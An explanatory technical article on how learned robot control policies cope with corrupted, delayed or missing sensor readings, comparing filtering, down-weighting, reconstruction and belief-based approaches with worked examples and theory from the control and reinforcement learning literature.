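# Handling corrupted or untrusted observations in learned control policies: filtering versus reconstruction

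## What a policy can do with an input it does not trust

A control policy is a function that turns observations, such as a distance reading, into actions, such as a motor command. In a learned policy, this function is usually a neural network trained mostly in simulation. The network produces an action for any input, even when a sensor fails or another machine sends a forged message, and nothing about the action shows that the input was bad. Designers therefore put a safeguard between the sensor and the policy, or train the policy on faulty inputs. They can discard a suspect input, reduce its influence, replace it with an estimate of what it should have been, or have the policy act on an explicit account of what is uncertain.

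### The control loop

The state of the world, for a robot, is its position, its speed and the things around it. Sensors deliver an observation, which depends on the state but seldom contains all of it. The policy maps the observation to an action, the action changes the state, and the loop repeats, often many times a second. During training, each step receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to raise the total.

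The usual mathematical form of a control problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In an MDP the agent always knows the true state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent instead receives only an observation o from a set of possible observations, and the function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′. Even if a policy's sensors reveal the whole state when they work, the policy faces a POMDP if those sensors can fail.

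Partial observation makes memory necessary. Kaelbling and colleagues' example is a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike: if its policy uses only the latest observation, it must do the same thing in every place with the same appearance. Their remedy is a belief, a probability distribution over the true state given everything observed so far. After action a and observation o, the old belief b becomes

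b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action, the factor O corrects it using the new observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a corridor has four cells, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A robot that is equally likely to be in any of the identical cells moves east, with a 10 percent chance of going the wrong way. If it does not reach the goal, its belief is 10 percent for cell 1 and 45 percent each for cells 2 and 4. If it moves east again and still does not reach the goal, the probabilities become 10, 16 and 74 percent. The two observations were the same, but the update also uses the actions, which is enough to locate the robot with fair confidence.

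A correctly computed belief contains everything in the past that bears on the next action. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) accordingly describes a POMDP as equivalent to a fully observable MDP whose states are beliefs. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so practical policies approximate them. Many use a recurrent network, which carries a vector of numbers from one step to the next as a compressed substitute for the full distribution. *Belief Memory* (2026) treats an agent's external memory as the same kind of substitute. Even rough memory helps when observations are missing. In *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025), a team with a recurrent world model (a learned predictor of what happens next) succeeded in 85.2 percent of trials when one agent's audio input was set to zero on half the steps, compared with 91.4 percent with the audio intact. *MEMBOT* (2025) cites a similar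 advantage for recurrent policies under sensor dropout but notes that few studies focus mainly on sensor outages.

### How observations go wrong

A corrupted observation is a sensor reading or message that differs from what a working, honest source would have delivered. The common forms are these:

- **Noise:** low light adds random variation to the pixels of a camera image.
- **Dropout:** a loose cable interrupts the signal, and the reading arrives as zero or not at all.
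- **Frozen sensor:** a range finder repeats 2.0 m while the robot moves.
- **Delay:** a camera frame arrives half a second late and shows where the car ahead used to be.
- **Occlusion:** mud covers a corner of the lens.
- **Small crafted perturbation:** an attacker shifts a joint-angle reading very slightly, in the direction that does most damage to the next action.
- **Replaced message:** an attacker takes over one robot in a team and sends the others invented positions.

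Frozen and delayed sensors both produce stale observations, which were accurate when taken but describe an earlier state of the world. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) simulate both faults together by reusing old frames for several steps. Each old frame is undamaged, so a check that examines one frame at a time has little to detect.

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard definition of a crafted perturbation, in which the attacker may replace the true observation o with any ô for which ‖ô − o‖ < ε, where ε is a small radius. The attacker may also choose to attack when the policy is most vulnerable. Someone who fully controls a sender is not bound by this radius, although a message far from the normal range is easier to notice.

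An attacker's knowledge matters as much as its position. Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, sort bad senders into four classes. A faulty sender has no aim. A naive sender manipulates messages without allowing for any defence, while a cautious sender stays within the range of normal messages in case there is one. An omniscient sender is an adaptive attacker, meaning one that knows the defence in use and optimises its corruptions to defeat it.

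### A robot, a wall and a reading of 9.0 m

Suppose a small robot drives towards a wall at 0.5 m per second and measures the distance every 0.2 seconds. The last reading was 2.0 m, so the next should be about 1.9 m, but the sensor returns 9.0 m, the top of its range. *Sensor models*, a set of course slides from Cornell (Helbling, 2026), lists missing an obstacle and reporting the maximum range among the typical errors of range finders. This can happen when a smooth surface reflects the beam away at an angle.

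A detector has to mark the reading as suspect. It can raise a false alarm, which marks a good input as suspect, or make a miss, which lets a bad one through. Xiong and colleagues train a network to reproduce normal sequences of observations and raise the alarm when its output differs too much from its input. A simpler test is enough for the robot, since nothing moving at 0.5 m per second can travel seven metres in a fifth of a second. But the reading could be correct and the alarm false, for example if the wall is a sliding door that has just opened.

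| Response | What the policy receives |
|---|---|
| None | 9.0 m |
| Reject and fill with zero | 0.0 m |
| Reject and mask | no distance, and a flag that the sensor is out |
| Reject and hold the last value | 2.0 m |
| Reject and drop the message, if the distance came from another robot | whatever the remaining robots sent |
| Reject and stop | nothing; a separate routine applies the brakes |
| Down-weight | about 1.92 m |
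| Reconstruct | 1.9 m |
| Act on a belief | 83% wall at about 1.9 m, 17% open path |

**Rejection** discards the suspect input, and its effect depends on what replaces it. If the input is a distance, zero means contact with the wall, so the robot brakes, which happens to be safe. On a speed sensor, the same zero could make a policy accelerate. A mask that marks the input as missing removes the ambiguity, provided the policy was trained with masks. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) tested this in simulation on policies that shape the plasma in a fusion device, using the actual pattern of broken diagnostics at the DIII-D tokamak (33 of 114 channels). A policy trained with 30 percent of its sensors missing at random held the shape to within 4.1 cm on average, compared with 5.4 cm for one trained with only 10 percent missing.

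If the robot holds the last value, its distance reading is off by only 10 cm at first. If the fault persists for three seconds at the same speed, the wall is half a metre away and the policy still receives 2.0 m. For that reason, Wang, He and Tan (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Incomplete and Noisy Observations*, distrust holding the last value in rapidly changing systems. They also object to stopping, which does little harm when a slow robot is in a corridor but can kill the occupants of a fast car. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest pulling over as a gentler fallback.

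**Down-weighting** keeps the suspect input but reduces its influence according to its estimated reliability. A Kalman filter is the natural tool. It keeps an estimate of the state and its variance, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the gap between each reading and its prediction. If the prediction is 1.9 m, the sensor reads 9 m, and both have a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the fraction is one half and the estimate jumps to 5.45 m. Walsh (2025), in *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering*, attributes such jumps to the assumption of Gaussian noise, under which readings far from the prediction are very rare. Engineers have responded by detecting and discarding outliers, adjusting the assumed noise, modelling outliers as a separate process, or assuming noise with heavier tails.

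The 1.92 m in the table comes from a rule in *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026), simplified here to one dimension. The rule squares the 7.1 m gap between the reading and the prediction, then divides by their combined variance, 0.02, which gives about 2,520. For an uncorrupted reading, the result would be below 6.63 in 99 cases out of 100. Because 2,520 is 380 times that threshold, the rule multiplies the sensor's assumed variance by 380, and the reading then moves the estimate by only 2 cm. A less extreme reading of 2.9 m would move it by 12 cm, so a moderate error does more harm under this rule than a very large one.

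**Reconstruction** replaces a suspect or missing input with an estimate of what it should have been. Here simple prediction is enough: subtracting the 0.1 m travelled from 2.0 m gives 1.9 m. After three seconds without a good reading, a prediction based on a speed that is off by 10% would be wrong by 15 cm, while the held value would be wrong by 1.5 m. Other methods denoise the suspect reading or fill in the damaged part of an image from its surroundings (inpainting). Xiong and colleagues use their denoiser's output only when the detector raises an alarm, and leave the trained policy unchanged. The danger of reconstruction is that an estimate such as 1.9 m looks exactly like a measurement. If the door has opened, the policy still receives the distance to a wall that is no longer there, and if a person has stepped in front of the robot, the prediction leaves that person out.

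**Acting on a belief** keeps both explanations of the 9.0 m reading. Suppose the sensor misses this wall one time in twenty, always returns 9.0 m when the path is open, and the probability of an open path before the reading was one in a hundred. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or 17 percent, that the path is open. A policy that receives this belief can slow down and measure again. The form of the belief matters, because the average of the two possibilities is about 3.1 m, a distance at which there is certainly no wall. Wang and colleagues let the policy take either the mean of the belief alone or the mean with its variance, but their belief is a single Gaussian, which cannot represent two separate possibilities. A second reading of 9.0 m would raise the probability of an open path to 80 percent if the sensor's misses were independent, but a broken sensor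 misses every time. Helbling gives a related warning that treating the individual beams of one scan as independent makes the model overconfident.

Practical systems combine these responses. Zollicoffer and colleagues accept a clean image, denoise a lightly corrupted one, and replace a heavily corrupted one with the world model's prediction. Wang and colleagues designed their method for missing values and ordinary noise. They left the case of a sensor that suddenly returns a totally different value, as the robot's does, to future work, and suggested down-weighting or discarding such values.

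### Two meanings of "filtering"

In arguments about untrusted inputs, "filtering" usually means discarding, as a spam filter discards mail, but in control theory it means estimating, which does not require discarding anything. Särkkä's (2013) textbook defines optimal filtering as a class of methods for estimating the state of a time-varying system from noisy, indirect measurements. A satellite navigation receiver filters in this sense when it computes its position from signal arrival times. The "Bayes filter" taught in robotics courses is the belief update given above.

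Both senses can apply to one device. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) studies validation gating, in which a Kalman filter ignores any measurement too far from its own prediction. The test uses the ratio calculated above for the wall. That ratio was 2,520 and the limit is 6.63, so the filter would ignore the reading. *NDKF* (2025) applies the same test but offers a choice between skipping the update, which rejects the reading, and inflating the assumed noise, which down-weights it. Or's paper also proves that gating makes the accepted readings less scattered than uncorrupted readings are. For a single sensor and a gate that passes 99 percent of uncorrupted readings, the formula gives a variance about 8 percent too small. A system that re-estimates its sensor noise from accepted readings alone can therefore tighten its gate and begin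 to reject good data.

Work on teams of agents uses "filtering" even more loosely. The "message filtering" of Mitchell and colleagues multiplies each message by the estimated probability that its sender is truthful, which is a form of down-weighting. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) describes a "message filter" that detects suspect messages and then reconstructs them. A result about "filtering" may therefore concern any of the responses in the table, and only the method's description shows which.

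### Live inputs and training data

Corruption can also enter earlier, in the data the policy learns from. Someone repairing recorded data has time and can use later readings to correct earlier ones, which estimation theory calls smoothing. A policy controlling a moving robot has to act before those later readings arrive. Wang and colleagues describe a 2008 method by Lizotte and others for recorded data with gaps. It samples several plausible completions of the missing values, learns from each completed data set, and combines the results. Any errors that remain after such repairs become part of the policy and affect its response even to good readings, so safeguards on the live sensors will not remove them.

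Designers also corrupt training data on purpose. The plasma policies, for example, were trained with randomly missing sensors. Xiong and colleagues train their denoiser by running attacks on recorded observations, so no physical robot has to fall during training.

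## Theory: what is lost when observations are discarded or out of date

Every rejection leaves the policy without a fresh reading for at least one step. The cost depends mostly on how quickly errors grow in the system under control. The simplest model that shows this has a single number as its state:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w(t),

where w(t) is random noise with mean zero and variance q. If a is greater than 1, any deviation grows by itself, like the lean of a broomstick balanced on end. If a is less than 1, deviations die away. For the robot driving towards a wall, a equals 1, because an error in its estimated distance stays the same size until wheel slip or a bump adds to it.

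### The critical arrival probability

Let P be the variance of the error in the current estimate of x. Without a new reading, the best estimate for the next step is a times the current one. Its error is a times the old error plus the new noise, so the variance grows from P to a²P + q. With a = 1.2 and q = 1, an estimate that starts out exact has an error variance of 1 after one missed reading, 2.4 after two and 11.8 after five.

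Now suppose that each reading arrives with probability p, independently of the others, and that a reading is exact, so the error drops back to zero when one arrives. The probability that exactly the last j readings are missing is p(1 − p)ʲ. The variance after j missed readings grows roughly as a²ʲ. The average variance is the sum of these products over all j, and its terms behave like [a²(1 − p)]ʲ. The sum is finite only if a²(1 − p) is less than 1, which means

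p > 1 − 1/a².

For a = 1.2 the threshold is about 0.31. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) proves that such a critical probability also exists for unstable systems with many state variables and noisy sensors, but in general it gives only upper and lower bounds for that probability.

The average variance rises steeply as the arrival probability p falls towards the threshold. With exact readings, it is q(1 − p)/(1 − a²(1 − p)). In the example, this gives 0.12 when 90 percent of readings arrive, 1.8 at 50 percent, 10 at 35 percent and 108 at 31 percent. A safeguard that discards one reading in ten does little harm here, but it could do serious harm on a link that already loses 60 percent of its messages. If a is 1, the average variance stays finite for any arrival probability above zero, and if a is below 1, it stays finite even with no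 readings.

Mo and Sinopoli (2010) showed in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* that the same formula usually holds for systems with several state variables if a is replaced by the system's largest growth factor (the largest eigenvalue of its matrix, in absolute value). The threshold does not depend on the amount of noise, so a more precise sensor cannot make up for too many lost readings. They also found exceptions in which the threshold is higher. In one such system, two quantities double in size at every step, one of them also changing sign, and a single sensor measures their sum. After two steps both have grown by a factor of four, so a second reading taken then measures the same combination and cannot separate them. The estimator needs readings from both odd and even steps. The usual formula would give a threshold of 0.75, but the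 true value is 15/16, or about 0.94.

In a later paper also called *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009) proved that the error variance settles into a stable distribution at any arrival probability above zero. Below the critical value, rare long gaps between readings make the mean of that distribution infinite. With a = 1.2 and only 20 percent of readings arriving, the last reading is at most three steps old more than half the time, and the standard deviation of the error is then at most 2.1. But about 1.2 percent of the time, the estimator has gone 20 steps or more without a reading, and the standard deviation is at least 58.

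The threshold also depends on how one measures error. Censi (2009), in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, showed that the average absolute error stays finite whenever p exceeds 1 − 1/|a|, which is only 0.17 in the example. When p is between 0.17 and 0.31, the average absolute error is therefore finite even though the average squared error is not. For a robot that falls over once its error passes some limit, the probability of a gap in observations long enough for the error to reach that limit is more useful than either average.

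### Holding the last value or predicting the next

The calculation so far assumes that the estimator predicts through the gap. Holding the last value is less accurate because it leaves out the system's motion. Suppose x starts at exactly 10, with a = 1.2 and q = 1, and the next five readings are missing. By the fifth missing reading, the predicted value is 1.2⁵ × 10, or 24.9, and the held value is 10. Both estimates miss the noise accumulated since the last reading, which has a variance of about 11.8 (a standard deviation of 3.4). Holding adds a further error of 14.9, so its mean squared error is about 233, roughly twenty times that of the prediction.

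The damage is greater when a controller acts on the held value. Suppose the controller adds −1.2 times its estimate at each step, which brings a known state to zero in one step. The first correction takes x from 10 to 0. If the controller still receives 10, it repeats the same correction, and apart from noise the state goes to −12, −26.4, −43.7 and −64.4 by the fifth missing reading. A controller that uses prediction would have computed that x was about 0 and applied almost no further correction.

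Prediction needs a model, which can be wrong. In the example without a controller, prediction beats holding as long as the assumed value of a is between 1.0 and about 1.32. This is a wide margin around the true value of 1.2, but it shrinks when a system hardly moves, because the held value is then nearly right. Holding needs no model, which helps explain why aircraft computers have held an old reading through a fault and why robot policies run queued actions computed from an old image.

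### How old a reading can be

Networking engineers use the term "age of information" for the time since the newest received reading was taken. Delayed and missing readings both increase this age, so the controller has to work forward from an old state. Soleymani, Baras and Johansson (2018), in *Stochastic Control with Stale Information*, derived the best way to do this for a linear system whose state the sensor measures exactly. The controller takes the last reading, applies the system's dynamics once for every step of age, and adds the effects of the actions taken since. It then treats the result as the true state. The remaining error comes only from the noise since the reading, and the controller's actions do not affect it.

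Soleymani and colleagues also asked how stale the information could become for a given quality of control. They simulated a system with a = 1.5 and a noise variance of 4 over 100 steps, and plotted the average age against the cost of control. The curve flattened as the permitted cost rose, so they inferred that there is a critical staleness above which no controller can stabilise the system. They gave no formula or value for it, but conjectured a connection with the minimum data rate that stabilisation requires.

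A sharp cut-off seems doubtful, at least for readings of constant age. If readings are always k steps old, the error variance is q(a²ᵏ − 1)/(a² − 1), which is finite for every finite k but grows very fast. In the simulated system it would be 4 at an age of one step, 181 at five and more than 10,000 at ten. Because each extra step more than doubles the variance in that system, even a large increase in the permitted cost allows only slightly older readings, and that alone would flatten the curve. In practice, this growth still limits how old a usable reading can be. With a = 1.2 and q = 1, a policy that tolerates a standard deviation of 3 can use readings up to four steps old, and doubling the tolerance to 6 extends this only to seven steps.

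Age is a crude guide to the value of a new reading, however. In *Relation between Value and Age of Information in Feedback Control* (Soleymani, Baras and Johansson, 2024), a device at the sensor decides when to send a reading over a channel whose use is penalized. The best rule sends a reading when the sensor's estimate differs enough from the controller's, and a rule that uses only age performs worse. In a simulated run with a = 1.1, the controller's information grew older from step 56 to step 87, yet a new reading would have had little value because the controller's estimate had by chance stayed close to the sensor's. The controller's estimate then drifted, and the device sent a reading at step 88. A policy at the receiving end usually has to rely on age, because it cannot compare its estimate with a reading it has not received. A fixed expiry time will therefore discard some old readings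 that are still useful and keep some that are not.

### Learning with delayed and missing states

These results assume that the controller knows a and q. A learned policy has to infer the dynamics from experience, and gaps in the observations make that harder too. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem for an MDP with S states and A actions, where the agent plays K episodes of H steps each. The paper covers both delayed and missing observations. Delayed states arrive in order but some steps late, and the delay can be random. When observations can go missing, each state reaches the agent with a certain probability and is otherwise never seen, and the agent knows when one is missing. In both cases the agent chooses its action based on the last state it saw and the actions it has taken since.

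Their measure is regret, the total reward that the agent loses over all K episodes while it learns, compared with the best possible policy under the same delays or losses. Without any impairment, the best achievable regret is about √(H³SAK). For delays they proved an upper bound of

Õ(min(H, D)^(5/2) · √(H³SAK)),

where D is the longest delay plus one and the symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms. In words, regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero, and a delay multiplies the bound by a factor that depends on its length. For missing observations the bound is

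Õ(√(H³S²AK)),

which is worse by a factor of √S. It also grows by about 1/λ² when the probability λ of seeing a state is small, because the agent learns a transition only when it sees two states in a row. If observations go missing with a probability somewhat below 1/A (under 20 percent with five actions), a different algorithm achieves Õ(H⁴√(SAK)) once K is large enough. This removes the extra dependence on S but depends more heavily on H.

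Chen and colleagues' bounds on the amount of experience an agent needs do not grow exponentially with the delay. An agent that treated every combination of an old state and the later actions as a new state would face S·Aᵈ combinations after a delay of d steps. With five actions and a delay of four steps, that is 625 for every original state. The bounds avoid this growth because all the combinations share the same one-step dynamics. Computation remains difficult, because finding the best policy under a constant delay is NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient method is known. The results also cover only problems with a finite list of states, which excludes most policies that work from camera images.

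Regret also leaves out the reward that even the best policy loses because it sees the state late. Chen and colleagues call this the gap, and show that it is zero if the dynamics are deterministic, since the agent can then compute the present state from an old one. In a random system, the gap can appear suddenly as the delay grows. They construct a problem with two states in which only the action at step d + 1 earns a reward, and the right action depends on the starting state. With a delay of d steps, the agent learns the starting state just in time and loses nothing. With one more step of delay, it has to guess and loses half the reward on average.

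They also measured the gap in a simulated chain of 20 states with five actions and ten steps per episode, where the two middle states give a reward of 1 per step. Moves went as intended 99 percent of the time in one version and 80 percent in the other.

| Constant delay | Reward lost per episode, 99% reliable moves | Reward lost per episode, 80% reliable moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.002 | 0.007 |
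| 2 steps | 0.136 | 0.178 |
| 3 steps | 0.208 | 0.323 |
| 4 steps | 0.212 | 0.328 |

In another test, the delay could grow by one step at each of the first three steps of an episode. When the probability of growth was 70 percent, the agent lost 0.081 and 0.119. Longer delays and less predictable moves both increased the loss, as the theory predicts. But the chain is an odd test of the theory, because one of the five actions leads towards the middle from every state. An agent that always chose this action would need no observations and should lose nothing through delay. The measured losses may come partly from how the runs began, because each started with a history of randomly drawn actions, and four of the five actions lead away from the reward. The two-state problem is clearer evidence that delay itself causes a loss. Chen and colleagues ran no experiments with missing observations.

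### When rejection pays

Gaps have a price, then, and rejection is worth it only if the alternative is worse. Let c be the probability that a suspect reading really is corrupted. If the policy rejects a good reading, it loses an amount V. If it acts on a corrupted reading, it suffers a harm H beyond what it would have suffered by rejecting it. (H is a cost here, no longer the number of steps.) Accepting the reading has an expected cost of c·H and rejecting it costs (1 − c)·V, so rejection pays when

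c·H > (1 − c)·V.

The probability c is easy to overestimate. Suppose that one reading in 1,000 is corrupted, and that a detector rejects 99 percent of corrupted readings and wrongly rejects 1 percent of good ones. Out of a million readings, it rejects 990 of the 1,000 corrupted ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 good ones. Only about 9 percent of the rejected readings are corrupted, so c is about 0.09. Under the rule above, rejection is then worthwhile only if acting on a corrupted reading is at least about ten times as harmful as losing a good one.

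For a fast car or a walking robot, the harm could easily be that large. If an attacker corrupts one reading in ten, however, 92 percent of the same detector's alarms are correct. A designer who sets the alarm threshold based on ordinary faults in effect assumes that corrupted readings are as common as those faults, and this assumption fails when someone attacks the system.

The value of a reading also changes from step to step. In the system with a = 1.2 and q = 1, suppose the policy either adopts a reading outright or uses its prediction, and the aim is to minimize the expected squared error of the estimate. Just after an exact reading, missing the next one gives an expected squared error of 1. With c at 9 percent, rejecting a reading is then better if corrupted readings are typically off by more than about 3.3. Once five readings are missing, the prediction has an error variance of 11.8,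 and rejecting is better only if corrupted readings are typically off by more than about 11.4. A sensible rule therefore becomes more willing to accept readings as a gap grows longer. A gate with a fixed width becomes less willing to accept them, and can permanently cut the policy off from its observations.

### Lock-out

The detector in the last example rejects only 1.1 percent of readings. Rejections scattered at random at that rate would leave the arrival probability far above its critical value, since a system with a = 1.2 can lose up to 69 percent of its readings. But a gate's rejections tend to come in runs, because each one makes the next more likely.

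The robot from the earlier example now has a gate that rejects any distance reading more than 0.3 m from the prediction. The prediction assumes a speed of 0.5 m per second, but the wheels slip and the robot moves at 0.4 m per second.

1. While the sensor works, each accepted reading corrects the estimate, and the speed error adds only 2 cm between readings.
2. The sensor then returns 9.0 m fifteen times in a row, over three seconds. The gate correctly rejects every one of these readings.
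3. Without corrections, the prediction drifts away from the truth by 2 cm per step.
4. The sensor recovers. Its first good reading differs from the prediction by 32 cm, so the gate rejects it.
5. The next good reading differs by 34 cm and the one after that by 36 cm. The gate rejects these too, and it will go on doing so.

From the sixteenth reading on, the sensor is accurate, but the gate tests each reading only against the estimate, which is wrong. If the fault had lasted ten readings instead of fifteen, the first good reading would have been 22 cm from the estimate and the filter would have recovered.

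A Kalman filter has some protection because its computed error variance grows during a gap, which widens the gate. This is usually enough if the model is accurate. But for a robot like this one, the gate widens at most with the square root of the number of missed steps, while the position error caused by a steady speed error grows in proportion to that number and eventually exceeds the gate. Tightening the gate, as Or described, makes the filter even more vulnerable.

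In a technical bulletin on navigation filters, NASA (2020) recommends that ground controllers be able to override the gate, which it calls the residual-edit test. They should also be able to widen the gate by resetting the filter's error variances without changing its current estimate. The bulletin recommends that the spacecraft carry a backup record of its trajectory that no measurement has altered since the start, so that the filter can restart from it if bad readings have spoiled the estimate.

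A small robot has no ground control, but it could count consecutive rejections and reopen the gate after, say, twenty. The gate would then accept the 9.0 m reading from a sensor that was still broken, and an attacker who knew the number could wait for the gate to reopen. A second sensor of a different kind would work better, because it can show whether the first sensor or the estimate is wrong.

### Gaps that depend on what they hide

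The critical arrival probability and the regret bounds for missing states are both derived assuming that observations are lost independently of the state. A gate violates this assumption because it rejects readings based on their values. Many physical faults violate it too. For example, a camera loses its image in the glare of a low sun, when other drivers also see badly.

Statisticians distinguish three types of missing data, and *Missingness-MDPs* (Wendland, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to control problems. Its example is a doctor who treats a patient using incomplete measurements.

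- **Missing completely at random:** the chance of a gap is the same in every state. A loosely attached thermometer drops out now and then.
- **Missing at random:** the chance depends only on values that the policy does observe. The heart rate goes missing more often when the recorded temperature is high.
- **Missing not at random:** the chance depends on values that are themselves missing. In the worst case, called self-censoring, a high temperature makes the temperature reading disappear.

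A missingness-MDP is a POMDP in which each feature of the state is either observed perfectly or missing, and a missingness function M gives the probability of each pattern of missing features in each state. The type of missingness determines whether a policy can ignore why features are missing. If data are missing at random, the observation has the same probability in every state that fits the visible values. This probability cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the belief update, so the policy can update its belief without knowing M.

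Under self-censoring, a feature's chance of going missing depends on its value, so that chance does not cancel out of the belief update. In one example from Wendland and colleagues, a feature has two possible values and goes missing 50 percent of the time at one and 90 percent of the time at the other. If the two values were equally likely beforehand, a gap raises the probability of the second to 0.9/(0.5 + 0.9), or 64 percent. A policy that treats the gap as uninformative stays at 50 percent. A policy that fills the gap with an average of past readings also ignores this evidence, and those readings include too few of the values that tend to go missing.

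Planning requires M even when the belief update does not. For example, a doctor deciding whether to pay for a test needs to know how often the test returns a result. Wendland and colleagues therefore estimate M by counting how often each pattern of gaps occurs in recorded data, then compute a policy with a standard POMDP solver. They proved that a finite amount of data is enough to find a policy as close to the best one as desired, with any desired level of confidence. The guarantee holds if the gaps depend only on features that are never missing. It also holds for some gaps that are not random, provided that features go missing independently of each other, whether a feature is missing does not depend directly on its own value, and every feature is visible at least some of the time. The system's dynamics must be known in advance, and they acknowledge that the guarantee needs far more data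 than is practical.

Their experiments used much less. One simulated an intensive-care patient with an infection, whom the doctor could test, treat with antibiotics or leave alone. In the other, a predator chased prey across a grid but could not always see it. The researchers collected between 10 and 10 million observations by choosing actions at random, and repeated each setting 20 times. When the assumed type of missingness was correct, the estimate of M approached the truth and the policy approached the best possible one. In the simplest version of the chase, where the prey disappeared completely at random, 100 observations were enough.

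Wrong assumptions about how features go missing caused problems in some cases. One of the algorithms assumes that features go missing independently, but the prey's two coordinates always disappeared together, and the algorithm's worst errors remained large however much data it received. In another version, the prey could hide in jungle cells, so whether its position was missing depended on the position itself, which is called self-censoring. None of the policies did better in that version than one computed by simply guessing that every feature is missing half the time. Self-censoring did less damage in the intensive-care task, where the policy came close to the best possible despite an imperfect estimate of M.

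Wendland and colleagues also tried general-purpose methods that learn or plan from simulated experience without a model of the gaps. These included PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without a memory of past observations. They did clearly worse on both tasks, although they found the best policy when no observations were missing. These results suggest that a policy with memory may not learn what gaps mean by itself, but the evidence is limited because each PPO policy trained for only a million steps and the competing method knew the dynamics.

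By these definitions, a gate that rejects readings for being surprising is a self-censoring sensor, the type for which recorded data are least informative. But unlike a sensor that sends no reading, the gate receives the readings it rejects, so a designer can log them and later compare them with an independent measurement to find out how often the gate was wrong and in which states.

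## Theory: when a reconstruction can stand in for the real observation

A rejected reading carried information about the world, and a reconstruction computed from earlier data cannot bring that back.

### No new information

Let h be everything the policy has received so far: the accepted readings, its own past actions and the flags that mark rejected readings. A reconstruction is some function of this history, r = g(h). Take any policy π that uses both h and r, and define a second policy π′ that receives only the history, computes g(h) itself and then acts as π would:

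π′(h) = π(h, g(h)).

The two policies take the same action after every history, so they earn the same reward. The best policy that receives only the history h therefore does at least as well as the best policy that also receives the reconstruction r. Once the history is known, the reconstruction doesn't change the probability of any state s: Pr(s | h, r) = Pr(s | h). This also holds for generative models that draw random samples, because random numbers unrelated to the state carry no information about it.

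The argument also covers what a reconstruction network learned in training, even if it trained on thousands of hours of recordings, because that knowledge is part of the function g and an optimal policy already takes full account of how the world behaves. A denoiser differs in that it also uses the suspect input. A blurred camera image still contains evidence, which a denoiser can use but which is lost if the image is rejected. If the history h includes the blurred image, the argument still applies, because the denoised version adds no information beyond what h already contains.

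### Why reconstruction still helps

The policy π′ has to compute g(h) itself, and many real policies cannot. Some have no memory, and many are frozen, meaning they are not updated after training on clean inputs. Such a policy cannot work out from a reading of 0.0 m that the wall was 2.0 m away a moment ago. If it receives a reconstructed reading of 1.9 m instead, it can act as it did in training, because the reconstruction summarizes the history in the only format the policy can use.

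The quality of a reconstruction matters much less when the policy can be retrained. The clearest theory comes from supervised prediction, where a model predicts a number from a row of measurements. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, proved that almost any smooth rule for filling gaps allows the best possible predictions, whatever causes the gaps, provided that a sufficiently flexible model trains on the filled-in data and has unlimited examples. For example, if the rule always fills a missing distance with 3.217 m, a real reading will almost never have exactly that value, so the model can learn that 3.217 m means the reading is missing. But the model must then respond to 3.217 m quite differently from 3.216 m, and such jumps take a lot of data to learn.

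In *Imputation for prediction*, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) tested how much it matters how accurately missing values are filled in when data are limited. They deleted 20 or 50 percent of the values at random from 19 datasets, filled the gaps using four methods of varying accuracy, and trained three kinds of model on the results. More accurate filling improved the predictions of the weaker models but made little difference to the strongest, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Adding flags to mark the missing values reduced the benefit further. The flags also improved predictions, even though the gaps were random and so revealed nothing about the missing values. This suggests that a designer who can retrain a policy should add flags before working on a better reconstruction. However, the evidence for control is indirect, because a wrong prediction in these tests never affected the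 next input.

### An obstacle on the left or the right

Even a frozen policy can incur large penalties by acting on a single best guess. Suppose an obstacle blocks either the left or the right half of a corridor, and the robot is missing the camera frame that would have shown which one. It can pass on the left, pass on the right or stop. The penalty is 100 for a collision, 10 for stopping and 0 for a clean pass. If the more likely guess is wrong with probability d, acting on it incurs an average penalty of 100d, so it beats stopping only when d is below 10 percent.

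| Probability of the likelier side | Act on the likelier side | Act on one random sample | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 80% | 20 | 32 | 10 |
| 90% | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| 95% | 5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The random sample represents a generative model that draws one plausible image, placing the obstacle on each side with that side's probability. When the probabilities are 95% and 5%, sampling nearly doubles the cost, because the model sometimes draws the unlikely image when the likely one is true.

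A reconstructed image with the obstacle on the left looks the same whether the probability that the obstacle was there was 51 or 99 percent. A policy that receives only this image cannot determine when to stop. If it also receives the probability, it can always choose the option with the lower expected loss, which is 10 at 50/50 and 5 at 95/5.

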